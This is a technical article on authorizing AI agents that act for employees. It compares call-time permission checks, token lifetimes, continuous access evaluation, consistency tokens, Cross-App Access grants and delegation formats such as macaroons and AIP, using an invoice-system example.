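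The delay from call-time checks is usually small. Pang and colleagues report that at the busiest times of one week, half of Zanzibar's ordinary checks took about 3 milliseconds or less, 99% took 20 or less and 99.9% took 93 or less. At 3 milliseconds each, an agent making 1,000 calls would wait 3 seconds. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) found that 99% of policy checks on an agent's tool calls took 0.24 milliseconds or less, although on an idle machine. All these checks, like Ibrahim and Li's, usually take far less time than a language model needs to choose its next action. Searches are the main exception, because one page of results can require tens or hundreds of checks.

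How a call-time check affects availability depends on where the company keeps its permission records. If they are in the same database as the invoices, the check adds no new point of failure, because the application already needs that database to return an invoice. A separate policy service does add one. If the invoice system and the policy service each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, a request that needs both will succeed about 99.8% of the time. That adds roughly 43 minutes of failures to a 30-day month. Google kept Zanzibar's global downtime below two minutes a quarter, but used more than 10,000 servers to run it.

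When access is checked at issuance, an agent that already has a token can keep working during an authorization server outage until the token expires, so a five-minute token covers at most the first five minutes.

Kasselman and colleagues prefer opaque tokens with introspection when a company wants its tokens to reveal less. The authorization server then receives a query whenever a resource server needs to look up a token, which gives it a partial record of which resource servers the agent has called. A central policy service receives more detail, including the number of each invoice. A check inside the invoice system discloses nothing new, because that system must handle the request anyway.

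Call-time checks often take less work to add than the last row of the table suggests. Most business applications already look up an employee's entitlements when she signs in herself. To cover her agent, they mainly need to match the token to her account and apply the agent's ceiling. The work is greater for applications that have only one shared login, or that check permissions in the user interface but not on the server.

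### How long can an agent keep access that its user has lost?

Suppose Maya's manager removes her permission to make payments while her agent holds a token with `invoices.pay`. If the token lasts for a time L and the removal comes t after it was issued, the agent keeps the excess access for L − t. If the removal is equally likely at any moment in the token's life, the average is:

> average excess = (1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2

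The worst case is L, which occurs when the manager removes the permission just after the authorization server issues the token. The table compares this worst case with the number of lookups for an agent that makes 1,000 evenly spaced calls.

| Method | Average excess | Longest excess | Lookups if the calls take a day | Lookups if they take an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-day token | 12 hours | 24 hours | 1 | 1 |
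| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 24 | 1 |
| Five-minute token | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 288 | 12 |
| Check at every call | None | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Long-lived tokens are riskier with agents because an agent can make many calls between the user losing access and the token expiring. At 1,000 calls a day, Maya's agent would make about 500 calls in the average 12 hours of excess access, compared with one or two in the average 2.5 minutes with five-minute tokens. Five-minute tokens therefore remove nearly all of the excess, and they need less than a third as many lookups as call-time checks if the 1,000 calls are spread over a day, or about 1% as many if the calls are all made within an hour.

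These figures assume that the authorization server looks up Maya's role each time it renews the token, and that its records are current. If it copies the roles from the personnel system once a night, the longest excess with a five-minute token is 24 hours and 5 minutes, and "None" in the last row becomes as much as 24 hours. A company should therefore find out how old its permission records are before it spends money on shorter tokens.

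Shorter token lifetimes also help only with permissions that affect what goes into the token. If a manager shares one legal invoice with Maya and later withdraws access, her role and scope stay the same, so her agent can get new tokens for `invoices.read` indefinitely. Only a call-time check will stop it from opening that invoice.

### Shorter tokens and introspection

Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials for agents as an alternative to explicit revocation (cancelling a credential before it expires). *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a version in which tokens last about five minutes. When a token expires, the agent has to request another, and the request fails if someone has revoked the agent's authority.

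Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes for its own services and moved away from them. Its *Continuous access evaluation* calls them a "blunt object" that made applications less reliable and worse to use "without eliminating risks". Some of these problems matter less for agents, which can renew a token without interrupting anyone. But an agent using five-minute tokens must renew 288 times a day, and a long task may stop if one renewal fails.

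With introspection, the resource server can also check whether a token is still valid, because the authorization server's reply includes an `active` field set to true or false. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) requires the authorization server to make every check that applies to the token, such as that it has not expired or been revoked, that its valid period has begun, that its signature is valid, and that it may be used at the resource server that sent the query.

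None of these checks establishes whether Maya may read invoice 7,312, or even whether she still has the role she had when the authorization server issued the token. If she changes departments and nobody revokes the token, the reply can still be `active: true` with the old scope. The standard lets an authorization server add checks, so a company could have it look up her role again at each introspection. Her role would then be as current as in a call-time check, but the lookup still wouldn't determine whether she may read that particular invoice.

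A resource server may cache introspection replies, which brings back some of the delay before a revocation takes effect. If the invoice system keeps each reply for a minute, 1,000 calls in an hour need only about 60 introspections, but a revoked token can work for up to a minute longer. Richer forbids caching a reply beyond the token's expiry and suggests that highly sensitive systems not cache at all.

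Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider and authorization server, doesn't offer introspection. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security company ERNW, Microsoft's reason is that an extra round trip for every API call adds too much overhead and doesn't scale. OAuth also has a standard way to revoke a token, but a revocation request goes only to the authorization server. A resource server that validates signed tokens by itself doesn't check whether they have been revoked, so it keeps accepting a revoked token. ERNW says this can last up to 90 minutes for an ordinary Entra token.

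### Notifying the resource server of a change

Microsoft's solution is continuous access evaluation (CAE). Entra notifies a service when something important happens to a user's account, so the service doesn't have to check each token with Entra. Suppose Maya's agent reads files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service, and an administrator revokes her sessions. Entra notifies SharePoint. The next time the agent presents its token, SharePoint finds the event and rejects the token, even though it hasn't expired. The reply instructs the client to get a new token, and Entra then prompts Maya to sign in again.

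The delays that Microsoft states depend on what has changed:

| Change | Stated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Someone disables or deletes the account, resets the password or revokes the user's sessions | Near real time, but sometimes up to 15 minutes |
| The user moves outside the permitted network addresses | None |
| An administrator changes a sign-in policy | Up to one day, or two hours for some updates |
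| An administrator changes group membership | Up to one day |

ERNW tested four Microsoft services, measuring each combination of service and event three times. SharePoint and Teams mostly rejected the old token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, the email service, often took up to 5 minutes, and rules about network location took effect at once. These results fit Microsoft's figures, but three measurements per combination are too few to find the worst case.

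The last row of Microsoft's table matters most for the intersection rule. When Maya moves to another department, her groups change, but her account stays open and her password stays the same. Microsoft's list of critical events doesn't include group changes. ERNW calls it an open question whether CAE picks up the removal of a role or group before the token expires, and didn't test it. If administrators can't wait for the change to take effect, Microsoft advises them to revoke the user's sessions. A company could do this automatically whenever an employee changes jobs, which should cut the delay from a day to at most 15 minutes in services that support CAE.

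Microsoft also lets tokens in CAE sessions last up to 28 hours, instead of the default of about an hour, because events can now end access when necessary. Microsoft's *Resilience with continuous access evaluation* presents the longer life as a benefit. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, agrees and calls a short-lived token that can be stopped only at renewal "the weaker deal". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) is more doubtful about the benefit.

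Graslie is right about a disabled account, which CAE handles within 15 minutes, while an ordinary token could work for another hour. But if a service reads Maya's groups from the token and gets no event when they change, the 28-hour token raises the average excess from 30 minutes to 14 hours, by the earlier formula. Companies can avoid this by setting a sign-in frequency in Entra, which ERNW found shortens the token's lifetime to 60 to 90 minutes.

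CAE's coverage is limited too. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's resources, and only 33 of those resources supported CAE. Even for those, the client has to ask for a CAE token each time, and some of Microsoft's own applications often didn't. Microsoft doesn't support CAE for guest accounts, and ERNW found no public interface that would let another company's server take part. Maya's invoice system therefore can't use CAE directly.

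The invoice system can use the open standards behind it. The Shared Signals Framework (OpenID Foundation, 2025) defines how one system sends signed security messages to another. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages. They include `session-revoked`, which reports that a session has ended, and `token-claims-change`, which reports that a value in a token has changed and gives the new one. In one example, the changed value is the user's role, so this message could notify the invoice system that Maya has moved.

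But products don't have to support it. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft on making products work together, requires support for at least one of three kinds of message: revoked sessions, changed credentials, and devices that start or stop complying with security rules. A product that sends only device messages would conform but send nothing when Maya changes departments. Some products go further. SailPoint's *Enhancement* announced that the company's identity software could now receive `token-claims-change`. A buyer should ask for that message by name and check that both the sender and receiver support it.

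A system that relies on messages also needs a way to detect a lost connection. Weeks may pass without a change to anyone's access, and the receiver can't tell such a quiet period from a broken connection just by waiting. The Shared Signals Framework therefore lets the receiver request a test message at any time. A sender must also announce a pause in the stream beforehand, but it can't do this if it crashes. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, has the server refuse requests once its information about revocations is older than a set limit. With a ten-minute limit, a lost connection would stop Maya's agent after ten minutes instead of letting it run on old permissions until the token expired.

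Kasselman and colleagues forbid the receiver from using tokens or cached decisions after a message has made them invalid. The invoice system must therefore reject the old token and clear any cached decisions for Maya.

### Why a call-time check can be out of date

Microsoft attributes its one-day delay for group changes to replication, the copying of data from Entra to services such as SharePoint. A service can therefore check its copy on every call and still use data that is a day old. Caching has the same effect. If the invoice system caches for five minutes the fact that Maya may make payments, payments could continue for up to five minutes after she loses that permission, as they could with a five-minute token.

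A delay of a few seconds may seem harmless, since Maya could have read the same invoice a moment earlier. Pang and colleagues describe a case in which it does matter, which they call the "new enemy" problem. Adapted to the invoice system, it goes like this:

1. Priya, in the legal department, has shared invoice 7,312 with Maya, and now removes her.
2. Priya then asks a colleague to add confidential notes about a lawsuit to the invoice.
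3. Maya's agent requests the invoice. The system loads the new notes but checks a copy of the permissions from before step 1, so it returns them.

Maya was never supposed to have the notes, and Priya did everything in the right order. A similar error can occur if Priya removes Maya from a folder and a colleague then moves documents into it. A system that applies these changes in the wrong order could show Maya the documents.

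Reading the newest permissions for every check would be slower and fail more often, because Google keeps copies of Zanzibar's data in more than 30 locations and each check would have to contact distant data centres. Pang and colleagues instead use a consistency token, which they call a zookie, to require fresh data only when the order of events matters. The token contains a time and grants no access.

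When the colleague saves the notes, the invoice system checks with Zanzibar whether he may edit the invoice. Zanzibar evaluates the request against the latest permissions and returns a zookie with a timestamp later than every permission change up to that point. The invoice system stores the zookie with the notes in a single operation. It sends that zookie to Zanzibar whenever someone asks to read this version of the invoice, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the timestamp. Priya removed Maya before the colleague saved the notes, so those permissions include the removal.

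This works because Zanzibar's database, Spanner, gives an event a later timestamp than any event that could have influenced it, even if the only link between them was a phone call. It also adds little overhead, because a nearby copy of the data is usually recent enough when a zookie is more than ten seconds old. Checks with zookies that old outnumber checks with newer ones by about 100 to 1.

A check that uses a zookie can still miss a recent change in permissions. If nobody has edited the invoice since Priya removed Maya, the stored zookie is older than the removal. Zanzibar may then use a slightly older copy of the permissions, and Maya's agent could briefly keep reading what she could read before. An application that can't accept this can send the zookie from the removal instead. Zanzibar always uses the latest permissions to approve a change to content, and it should do the same for a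 payment.

A smaller company with one database can avoid the problem by reading the invoice and Maya's permissions in the same transaction. It should be careful if it later adds a cache or a second copy of the database for speed.

### The gap between the check and the action

Even a check against current records confirms only what a user may do at the time of the check. On Monday, Maya's agent schedules a $450 payment for Friday, and the invoice system confirms that she may make it. On Wednesday, she loses that permission. Unless the system checks again, the payment will still go out on Friday.

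*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's task can leave behind queued work, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials passed to other software. Stopping the agent or revoking its token doesn't necessarily stop any of these. The paper also notes that cancelling a task in MCP relies on the cooperation of the software running it, and doesn't prove that all the task's effects have ended.

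The payment system can close most of this gap by storing the job under the names of Maya and her agent and repeating the full check just before the transfer. A stored record of Monday's approval isn't enough. The company must decide whether the permission is needed at approval or at transfer. If Maya herself approved the bill on Monday, the company may want that approval to stand after she changes jobs, as it would for a paper purchase order. The case for this is weaker when her agent scheduled the payment, since she may never have looked at it. A permission check can't reverse a transfer once the bank has accepted it.

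The data can also change while the permissions stay the same. Suppose the agent reads that invoice 212 is for $450, someone changes the supplier's bank account, and the agent then pays the invoice. Maya is allowed to pay it either way, so the check on her entitlements passes. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this kind of error, which arises because an agent's successive tool calls don't run as a single operation. Its benchmark has 66 tasks, and its defences include rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring whether the data has changed and merging two tool calls into one. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which found only two papers on the subject, reports that the defences together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

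Two-thirds of the flawed runs therefore remained. The invoice system can do better for its own data by numbering each version of an invoice. The agent includes the number of the version it read in its payment request, and the system refuses the request if the invoice has changed since. The system has to compare the versions, check the permissions and record the payment in one transaction, because otherwise another change could occur between these steps.

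Neither check can remove data that the agent has already read. If it copied Maya's 400 invoices into its notes on Monday, they will still be there on Wednesday, even if the agent gets a new token or the server checks each call. The company has to delete those notes or check her permissions again before the agent uses the notes.

### Which check should a company use?

Checking only at issuance makes sense when everyone with a role has the same access and the company can tolerate users keeping that access for a few minutes after they lose the role. For example, all travel staff may read a catalogue of approved hotels. The authorization server checks the user's role and issues a five-minute token, and the catalogue checks only the token and its scope. A company with 50 such services avoids adding a user lookup to each.

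The invoice system needs the call-time check because people with the same role may read different invoices. Some companies may want to rely on that check alone, issuing every agent the same broad token and letting the invoice system enforce Maya's entitlements and the agent's ceiling. Surapani and colleagues support checking every access when it happens, a long-standing security principle called complete mediation, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. Muruaga likewise objects to permissions that stay fixed for a whole session.

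This would keep the agent within Maya's permissions as long as every function in the invoice system ran the check. But if a developer forgot the check in the bulk export, an agent with the broad token could download all 10,000 invoices. A check at issuance would have prevented that by leaving `invoices.export` out of the token. With only one broad scope, Maya also couldn't let the agent read invoices without letting it pay them.

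If a request must pass both checks, Maya's agent is stopped as soon as either check reflects that she has lost a permission, but it can't use a new permission until both checks reflect it. If the company gives her permission at noon to make payments, the invoice system may record this at once, but her agent's token won't include `invoices.pay` until the agent gets a new one. A delay in granting access is safer than a delay in removing it, and the agent can shorten the wait by requesting a new token when the server reports a missing scope.

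For Maya's invoices, it is probably best to check roles at issuance, use tokens that last between five minutes and an hour, and check every request at call time. Reads can use permissions that are a few seconds old, as long as the system handles newly added content correctly. Payments should use the latest records. Token lifetime matters less here than for the hotel catalogue, because the call-time check will catch a lost permission before the token expires.

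Network reliability can also change this choice. A warehouse that loses its network connection several times a day can't depend on a distant policy service for every request. It could keep a local copy of the permissions and refuse requests once the copy is more than, say, an hour old. If it would be too dangerous for revoked access to keep working for an hour, as it might be for large payments, the agent should have to wait until the connection returns.

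## What happens when a request crosses to another organisation or another agent?

So far, Maya's employer has run the identity provider, the authorization server and the invoice system. Suppose it instead rents the invoice system from another company. That company has its own authorization server and its own account for Maya, and it keeps the records of who may read which invoice. Her employer still signs her in and decides which agents its staff may use. Applying the intersection rule therefore requires information from both organisations. The rule is even harder to apply if the expense agent hands part of the job to other agents, because each of them needs some of Maya's authority.

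### Cross-App Access in four steps

With ordinary OAuth, the agent would send Maya to the provider's authorization server to approve the access herself. Her employer's identity provider wouldn't see that approval, so the employer couldn't control or list the connection. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft of the IETF's OAuth group, describes a way to send the request through the employer instead. The method is better known as Cross-App Access, and it requires that the provider already trust the employer's identity provider to sign Maya in.

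1. Maya signs in to the expense agent through her employer's identity provider, which gives the agent a signed statement of who she is.
2. The agent sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the invoice provider's authorization server. It lists the scopes it wants. The identity provider checks the employer's policy and issues the grant, called an ID-JAG.
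3. The agent presents the ID-JAG to the provider's authorization server and proves its own identity there. That server issues an access token.
4. The agent calls the invoice system with the access token.

The main claims in the ID-JAG might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "maya-4471",
  "aud": "https://auth.invoices.example.net",
  "client_id": "expense-agent",
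  "resource": "https://api.invoices.example.net",
  "scope": "invoices.read invoices.pay",
  "iat": 1796464500,
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

The audience is the provider's authorization server, because the agent exchanges the ID-JAG there for an access token. The `resource` claim identifies the invoice system. The `client_id` claim is the agent's identifier at the provider, and the authorization server must refuse the ID-JAG if any other client presents it. A thief with a copy of the ID-JAG would therefore also need the agent's credentials to use it.

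Nobody asks Maya to approve anything in step 3. The third set in the intersection rule is what the user granted, but here an administrator at her employer decides which scopes the agent may use for staff. That is reasonable for invoices, which belong to the employer. The agent can also repeat step 2 while Maya is away if the identity provider accepts a refresh token in place of her sign-in statement. Parecki and colleagues recommend that the identity provider then use current information about her, so that a change of department affects the next grant.

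### Two chances to narrow the scope

Suppose Tom may read invoices but not pay them, and the agent asks for three scopes on his behalf:

| Stage | Scopes | Reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's request | `invoices.read`, `invoices.pay`, `invoices.export` | |
| Grant from the employer's identity provider | `invoices.read`, `invoices.pay` | The employer doesn't let agents download invoices in bulk |
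| Access token from the provider's authorization server | `invoices.read` | Tom's account at the provider has no payment role |

The identity provider has records of whether Tom still works for the company, how he signed in and whether the company has approved the agent. It can also refuse to issue the grant until he signs in again by a stronger method. But it probably has no record that invoice 7,312 belongs to the legal department, or that a manager shared another invoice with Tom this morning. The invoice provider has those records, but it may not have received the news that Tom resigned an hour ago.

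Parecki and colleagues let the provider's authorization server grant fewer scopes than the ID-JAG contains, based on its own policy, but they don't require it to compare the scopes with what Tom may do. A server that copied `invoices.pay` from the grant into the access token would comply with the draft. In an appendix about AI agents, they describe an agent's actions as constrained by the user's identity, role and permissions, but none of their processing rules applies this constraint. As in the single-company case, the invoice system has to check each request itself.

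The employer's decisions can also take a while to reach the provider. In the draft's sample messages, the grant lasts five minutes but the access token lasts a day. If the employer withdraws its approval of the agent just after step 3, the agent could keep reading invoices until the next day, unless the provider issues shorter-lived tokens or receives a message about the change.

### Who decides the scope?

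Early versions of the draft left some readers unsure how much authority the grant has. In December 2025, Judith Kahrer, who was working on an implementation, asked the OAuth group's mailing list whether the provider's server should issue whatever scope the ID-JAG contains. She wanted the draft to make the `scope` claim mandatory. If the claim is missing, the two servers may assume different defaults, and the agent could get different access from what the user agreed to. She proposed issuing only scopes that are in both the grant and the agent's token request, and cited RFC 7521, an older OAuth standard that limits a token's scope to what the grant allows.

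Aaron Parecki replied that the service provider's server has the final decision and "should not blindly trust the scope values in the ID-JAG". His example was a chat service that lets any client read and write in channels the user has already joined, but lets a client join new channels only if the user has approved this in person. If an ID-JAG contained `channels:join`, the chat service would leave that scope out of the access token. McGuinness added that the authors chose a grant, rather than letting the identity provider issue access tokens directly, so that the service provider would keep complete control over its own tokens.

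Kahrer replied that they agreed, and suggested citing the RFC 7521 limit in the rules. Version 04 of the draft, from May 2026, still makes `scope` optional and doesn't cite that limit, though the limit presumably applies anyway because ID-JAG builds on the same standard. The discussion settled which server makes the final decision but didn't produce a rule about entitlements. Parecki's chat service restricts clients to the user's own channels only because the chat company chose that policy.

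### Restrictions that disappear on the way

A limit can be correct in one organisation's records and missing from the credential that the other organisation receives. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential properly and delivers the summary to Bob. Their condition for avoiding this covers the whole path, and in words it is:

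> effects that the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects that the approved policy allows

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Delivery to Bob is on the left but not on the right, so the condition fails even though the credential is valid.

This could happen in Cross-App Access. The agent can request scopes and also structured authorization details, such as permission to pay up to $450 on invoice 212. When a request contains both, Parecki and colleagues let either server derive the scopes from the details, and they only recommend keeping the two consistent. If a server turned the payment details into `invoices.pay` and dropped the rest, the agent could pay any bill within both Maya's limit and its own. To prevent this, the provider should copy the details into the access token and have the invoice system enforce them.

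### Matching Maya to an account

None of the provider's records about Maya help if its server attaches the grant to the wrong account. For each identity provider it trusts, the server needs a rule for getting from the claims in the grant to a local user. Several claims can help:

| Claim | What it identifies |
| --- | --- |
| `iss` | The identity provider |
| `tenant` | The employer, if the identity provider serves several companies |
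| `sub` | Maya, in the identity provider's records |
| `sub_id` | Maya, under SAML, an older sign-in standard |
| `aud_tenant` | The employer's area at the invoice provider |
| `aud_sub` | Maya, in the invoice provider's records |
| `email` | Maya's email address |

Many companies can use the same identity provider and share one issuer address. In that case, Parecki and colleagues require `sub` to be unique only within each company. Suppose two of these companies use employee numbers as `sub`, and Maya and an employee of the other company are both `4471`. If the invoice provider matched only `iss` and `sub`, that employee could use a genuine grant to read Maya's 400 invoices. The invoice provider therefore has to match `iss`, `tenant` and `sub` together. Client identifiers have the same problem because some providers reuse them across customers.

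An identity provider may also give each application a different identifier for the same person, to make it harder for applications to compare their records. The expense agent might know Maya as `maya-4471`, while the invoice provider knows her as `u-88`. The ID-JAG must contain the identifier that the invoice provider would receive if Maya signed in there. If it contained the agent's identifier instead, the invoice provider would find no account and might create a second one, since the draft lets it create accounts on first use. The new account would lack Maya's entitlements, so her agent would probably be able to do less than she can. But if every new account starts with a default role, the agent could do something that Maya can't.

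For SAML, the provider must compare every field it normally uses to identify a user. A name may be unique only within one service, so matching the name alone could select someone else. The draft recommends that an ID-JAG contain an email address, `aud_sub` or both. Matching on `aud_sub` is safer because companies reassign email addresses.

### The agent's identity at the provider

The provider also needs to know which agent is calling, to apply that agent's ceiling. Parecki and colleagues allow an actor token in step 2, but leave it to later extensions to define how the identity provider should check it and whether the ID-JAG should then contain an `act` claim. They warn that an application could combine Maya's genuine sign-in with an unrelated agent's token to get a grant that overstates the agent's authority.

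If the expense agent and the travel agent share the assistant app's registration, the provider may therefore be unable to tell them apart. The draft's own AI example avoids the problem by giving the agent its own registration, with a web address as its identifier. Companies that use Cross-App Access should do the same for now. Version 04 of Parecki and colleagues' draft was still current on 22 October 2026, a month before it was due to expire.

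### From one agent to the next

An ID-JAG covers a single crossing. If the invoice provider then needs to call a bank, it can't send the same ID-JAG to the bank's authorization server. Someone has to get a new one from an identity provider that the bank trusts, or use another mechanism. The expense agent also can't let another agent use Maya's sign-in statement, because the identity provider must check that it issued the statement to the client presenting it.

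Suppose the expense agent hands receipt matching to a matching agent, which starts a short-lived helper to read invoice 212. The company may want a record of which agents took part. It may also want proof of that record, so that it doesn't have to trust a single server. And it will want authority to narrow at each step, so that the helper can't do more than the matching agent. A design can provide one of these without the others. For example, a token can list all three agents accurately but give each of them all of Maya's access, or it can grant less access at every step without naming any agent.

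### Attenuation with a macaroon

Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, enforce attenuation, the rule that authority may narrow but never widen along a chain. They use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a piece of text to produce a short signature. Anyone who has the key and the text can recompute the signature, but nobody can derive the key from the signature.

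The invoice system keeps a secret key K and creates a macaroon for Maya's expense agent. Each agent then adds a restriction before passing the macaroon on:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "user = maya-4471")    invoice system
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action = read")       expense agent
s2 = HMAC(s1, "invoice = 212")       matching agent
```

Each signature is the key for the next one. The helper receives the three pieces of text and s2, but not s0 or s1. When it asks for an invoice, the invoice system starts from K, recomputes the signatures in order and compares the last one with s2. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

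If the helper deletes "invoice = 212", the invoice system's calculation ends at s1, which doesn't match s2. The helper would need s1 to make the shorter macaroon valid, and it can't compute s1 from s2. It can add "action = pay", but the invoice system would then refuse every request, because each would have to be both a read and a payment. The agents can add restrictions without contacting the invoice system, but they have to pass on only the newest signature, because anyone who gets s1 can read more than invoice 212.

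This guarantees the following order:

> helper's authority ⊆ matching agent's authority ⊆ expense agent's authority

Attenuation keeps later agents within the first agent's authority, but it doesn't check what Maya may access. If the expense agent had started with a macaroon for a service account that can read all 10,000 invoices, it could pass on a correctly narrowed macaroon for the legal department's invoices, even if Maya can't read them. And even if it had started with exactly Maya's 400, she might lose access to some of them tomorrow. The invoice system therefore still has to look up `maya-4471` when the helper's request arrives.

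*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes a competing format, objects that every server that checks macaroons needs the secret key and could use it to forge them. This is harmless if the invoice system both issues and checks its own macaroons, since it controls the invoices anyway, but if the travel system shares the key, either system could create tokens for the other. Prakash also considers macaroon restrictions too simple for budgets and time limits. This seems too harsh, because a server can accept any restriction it knows how to check, and expiry times are a common one.

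CAPMAS (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) applies macaroons to groups of agents. According to Zhou and Zhang, it chooses scopes by their meaning, then uses macaroons to prevent later agents from widening them. Zhou and Zhang note that the attenuation is cryptographic, but the choice of scopes may depend on a model. If a model wrongly decided that matching receipts required `invoices.export`, the macaroons would still limit every later agent to that scope, but they wouldn't correct the mistake.

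### Returning to the authorization server at every step

With token exchange, the matching agent and the helper each get their own token from the authorization server. The server can look up Maya's current role each time, refuse an agent that the company hasn't approved and log the whole chain. Whether each token is narrower than the last still depends on the server's policy. The server can include a record of the original chain by nesting `act` claims, although Prakash criticises token exchange for leaving no such record. A better objection is that anyone relying on the record has to trust the server. Krishnan and colleagues' draft on verifiable actor chains addresses this, as does McGuinness's draft on hop proofs, in which each agent signs its own step.

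A company may not want a token exchange every time one of its own services calls another. A payment request might pass through a dozen internal services, and each needs a record that Maya started it. Transaction tokens, another OAuth proposal, carry that record along the chain. A version for agents adds fields for the agent and the person or system it acts for. According to Prakash, this version works only within one organisation's systems and doesn't narrow authority, so each service gets as much authority as the one before. An attacker who took over the last service could do anything the original request allowed.

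### Letting the agent make narrower tokens

*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for OAuth clients to narrow tokens themselves. The expense agent sends the authorization server a public key and receives a delegation token that contains it. The agent can then write a narrower token, put the delegation token inside it and sign the result with the matching private key. In one of the draft's examples, a client with a 30-day delegation token for reading and sending email creates a one-hour token that only allows reading.

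The invoice system checks the authorization server's signature on the delegation token and the agent's signature on the new token. It also checks that the new token's permissions and lifetime stay within those of the delegation token. No other server holds a secret that would let it forge the agent's signature, which removes Prakash's main objection to macaroons. Agents can repeat the process to form a chain. The chain can be any length unless the authorization server sets a maximum depth, which must then decrease at each step.

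The authorization server receives only the first request, so it has no record of which services use the narrower tokens, or when. Li and colleagues present this as a privacy advantage. For an employer it is partly a drawback, because the agent has to keep the log of what it delegated. The authorization server also can't check Maya's role again until the agent renews the delegation token, which in the example could be a month later. Anyone who steals the agent's private key can create tokens up to the full scope of the delegation token, and the authorization server may then have to revoke the whole chain.

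Li and colleagues allow `sub`, the user's identifier, only in the original delegation token, where it applies to the whole chain. This prevents an agent from replacing Maya's name with the finance director's. But one of their sample tokens breaks this rule, with an outer `sub` that names a service and an inner one that names the user. An invoice system that read the outer field would look up the wrong entitlements. The system should take the user only from the part that the authorization server signed, and reject any token that has a second `sub`.

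### What the AIP tests found

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) combines names, signatures and narrowing in one token. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block. Each agent that delegates then adds a block signed with its own key, which names the next agent, states the purpose and reduces the permissions. Anyone can check the signatures with public keys. In Prakash's main example, the permissions narrow like this:

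| Agent | Tools | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator | All | $5.00 |
| Research analyst | Search and browse | $0.50 |
| Short-lived helper | Search | $0.10 |

The helper can add a final block that reports the result and the cost ($0.03 in the example), but by default nobody else confirms this report.

Prakash tested two implementations, in Python and Rust. Both rejected all 100 attempts to widen a token by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry time. Prakash then ran six kinds of attack 100 times each and compared AIP with ordinary signed tokens:

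| Attack | Rejected by AIP | Rejected by ordinary signed tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using a tool outside the delegated scope | 100 | 100 |
| Reusing an expired token | 100 | 100 |
| Signing with the wrong key | 100 | 100 |
| Altering the token | 100 | 100 |
| Delegating more often than allowed | 100 | 0 |
| Delegating without a stated purpose | 100 | 0 |

The results differ only in the last two rows, which test rules that AIP has and ordinary tokens don't. Repeating the tests also adds little, because a correct signature check will reject the same kind of forgery every time. The results show that the checks work as designed, but not how AIP would fare against attackers who look for ways around them. Prakash says that AIP doesn't protect against some attacks, including an agent that misuses permissions it really has and a server that skips the checks.

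AIP added little delay in tests. Checking a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond, and the token was under 2.5 kilobytes. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added an average of 2.4 milliseconds to tasks that took 2.7 seconds. All the tests ran on one computer, so the results exclude network delays, such as the time to fetch another organisation's public keys.

AIP's permissions concern tools, and its tests don't cover a user's entitlements. A chain that permits `get_invoice` passes every check whether the request is for invoice 212 or invoice 7,312. In Prakash's walkthrough, the first block identifies the system the person uses rather than the person's account. The invoice provider would need to add Maya's identifier and look up her permissions, as with any other token.

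### Choosing a design

| Design | Record of the agents | Proof of the chain | Narrowing at each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token exchange | Yes, if the server nests `act` claims | Only the server's word | Only if the server's policy requires it |
| Token exchange with signed hops | Yes | Yes | Only if the server's policy requires it |
| Transaction tokens for agents | The current agent and the party behind it | Only the server's word | No, according to Prakash |
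| Macaroons, including CAPMAS | No, unless something else adds it | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues' delegation tokens | Keys, but not necessarily names | Which keys signed | Yes |
| AIP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AIP has the most complete row, but it isn't necessarily the best choice for Maya's employer. When one company runs all the agents, it is probably simpler to use token exchange at every step with a policy that only lets scopes narrow. The authorization server can check whether Maya has changed jobs before it issues the helper's token, which none of the offline designs can do. The offline designs are more useful when an agent starts hundreds of brief helpers, or when the agents belong to organisations that share no authorization server. Signed steps are worth the trouble mainly when those organisations might later dispute who asked for a payment.

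### Limits that several agents share

A chain of delegations can exceed a limit on the whole task even if each step narrows permissions correctly. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one, so together they can buy two. If Maya allows $450 for courier bills and the expense agent gives two helpers a $450 limit each, the helpers can spend $900 in total. AIP doesn't prevent this, because its budgets limit each token separately and the server that checks them doesn't track total spending.

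Before a helper pays, the payment system should check how much of the task's total is left and reserve the amount in a single step, so that two helpers can't both claim the last $450. If a payment times out, the bank may still have made it, so the system should keep the money reserved until it finds out. Any retry should use the same payment identifier, so that the bank can recognise the repeat. Zhou and Zhang note that this is harder with agents than with ordinary software, because an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the request, splitting it or switching to another tool. The second attempt may then look like a new payment.

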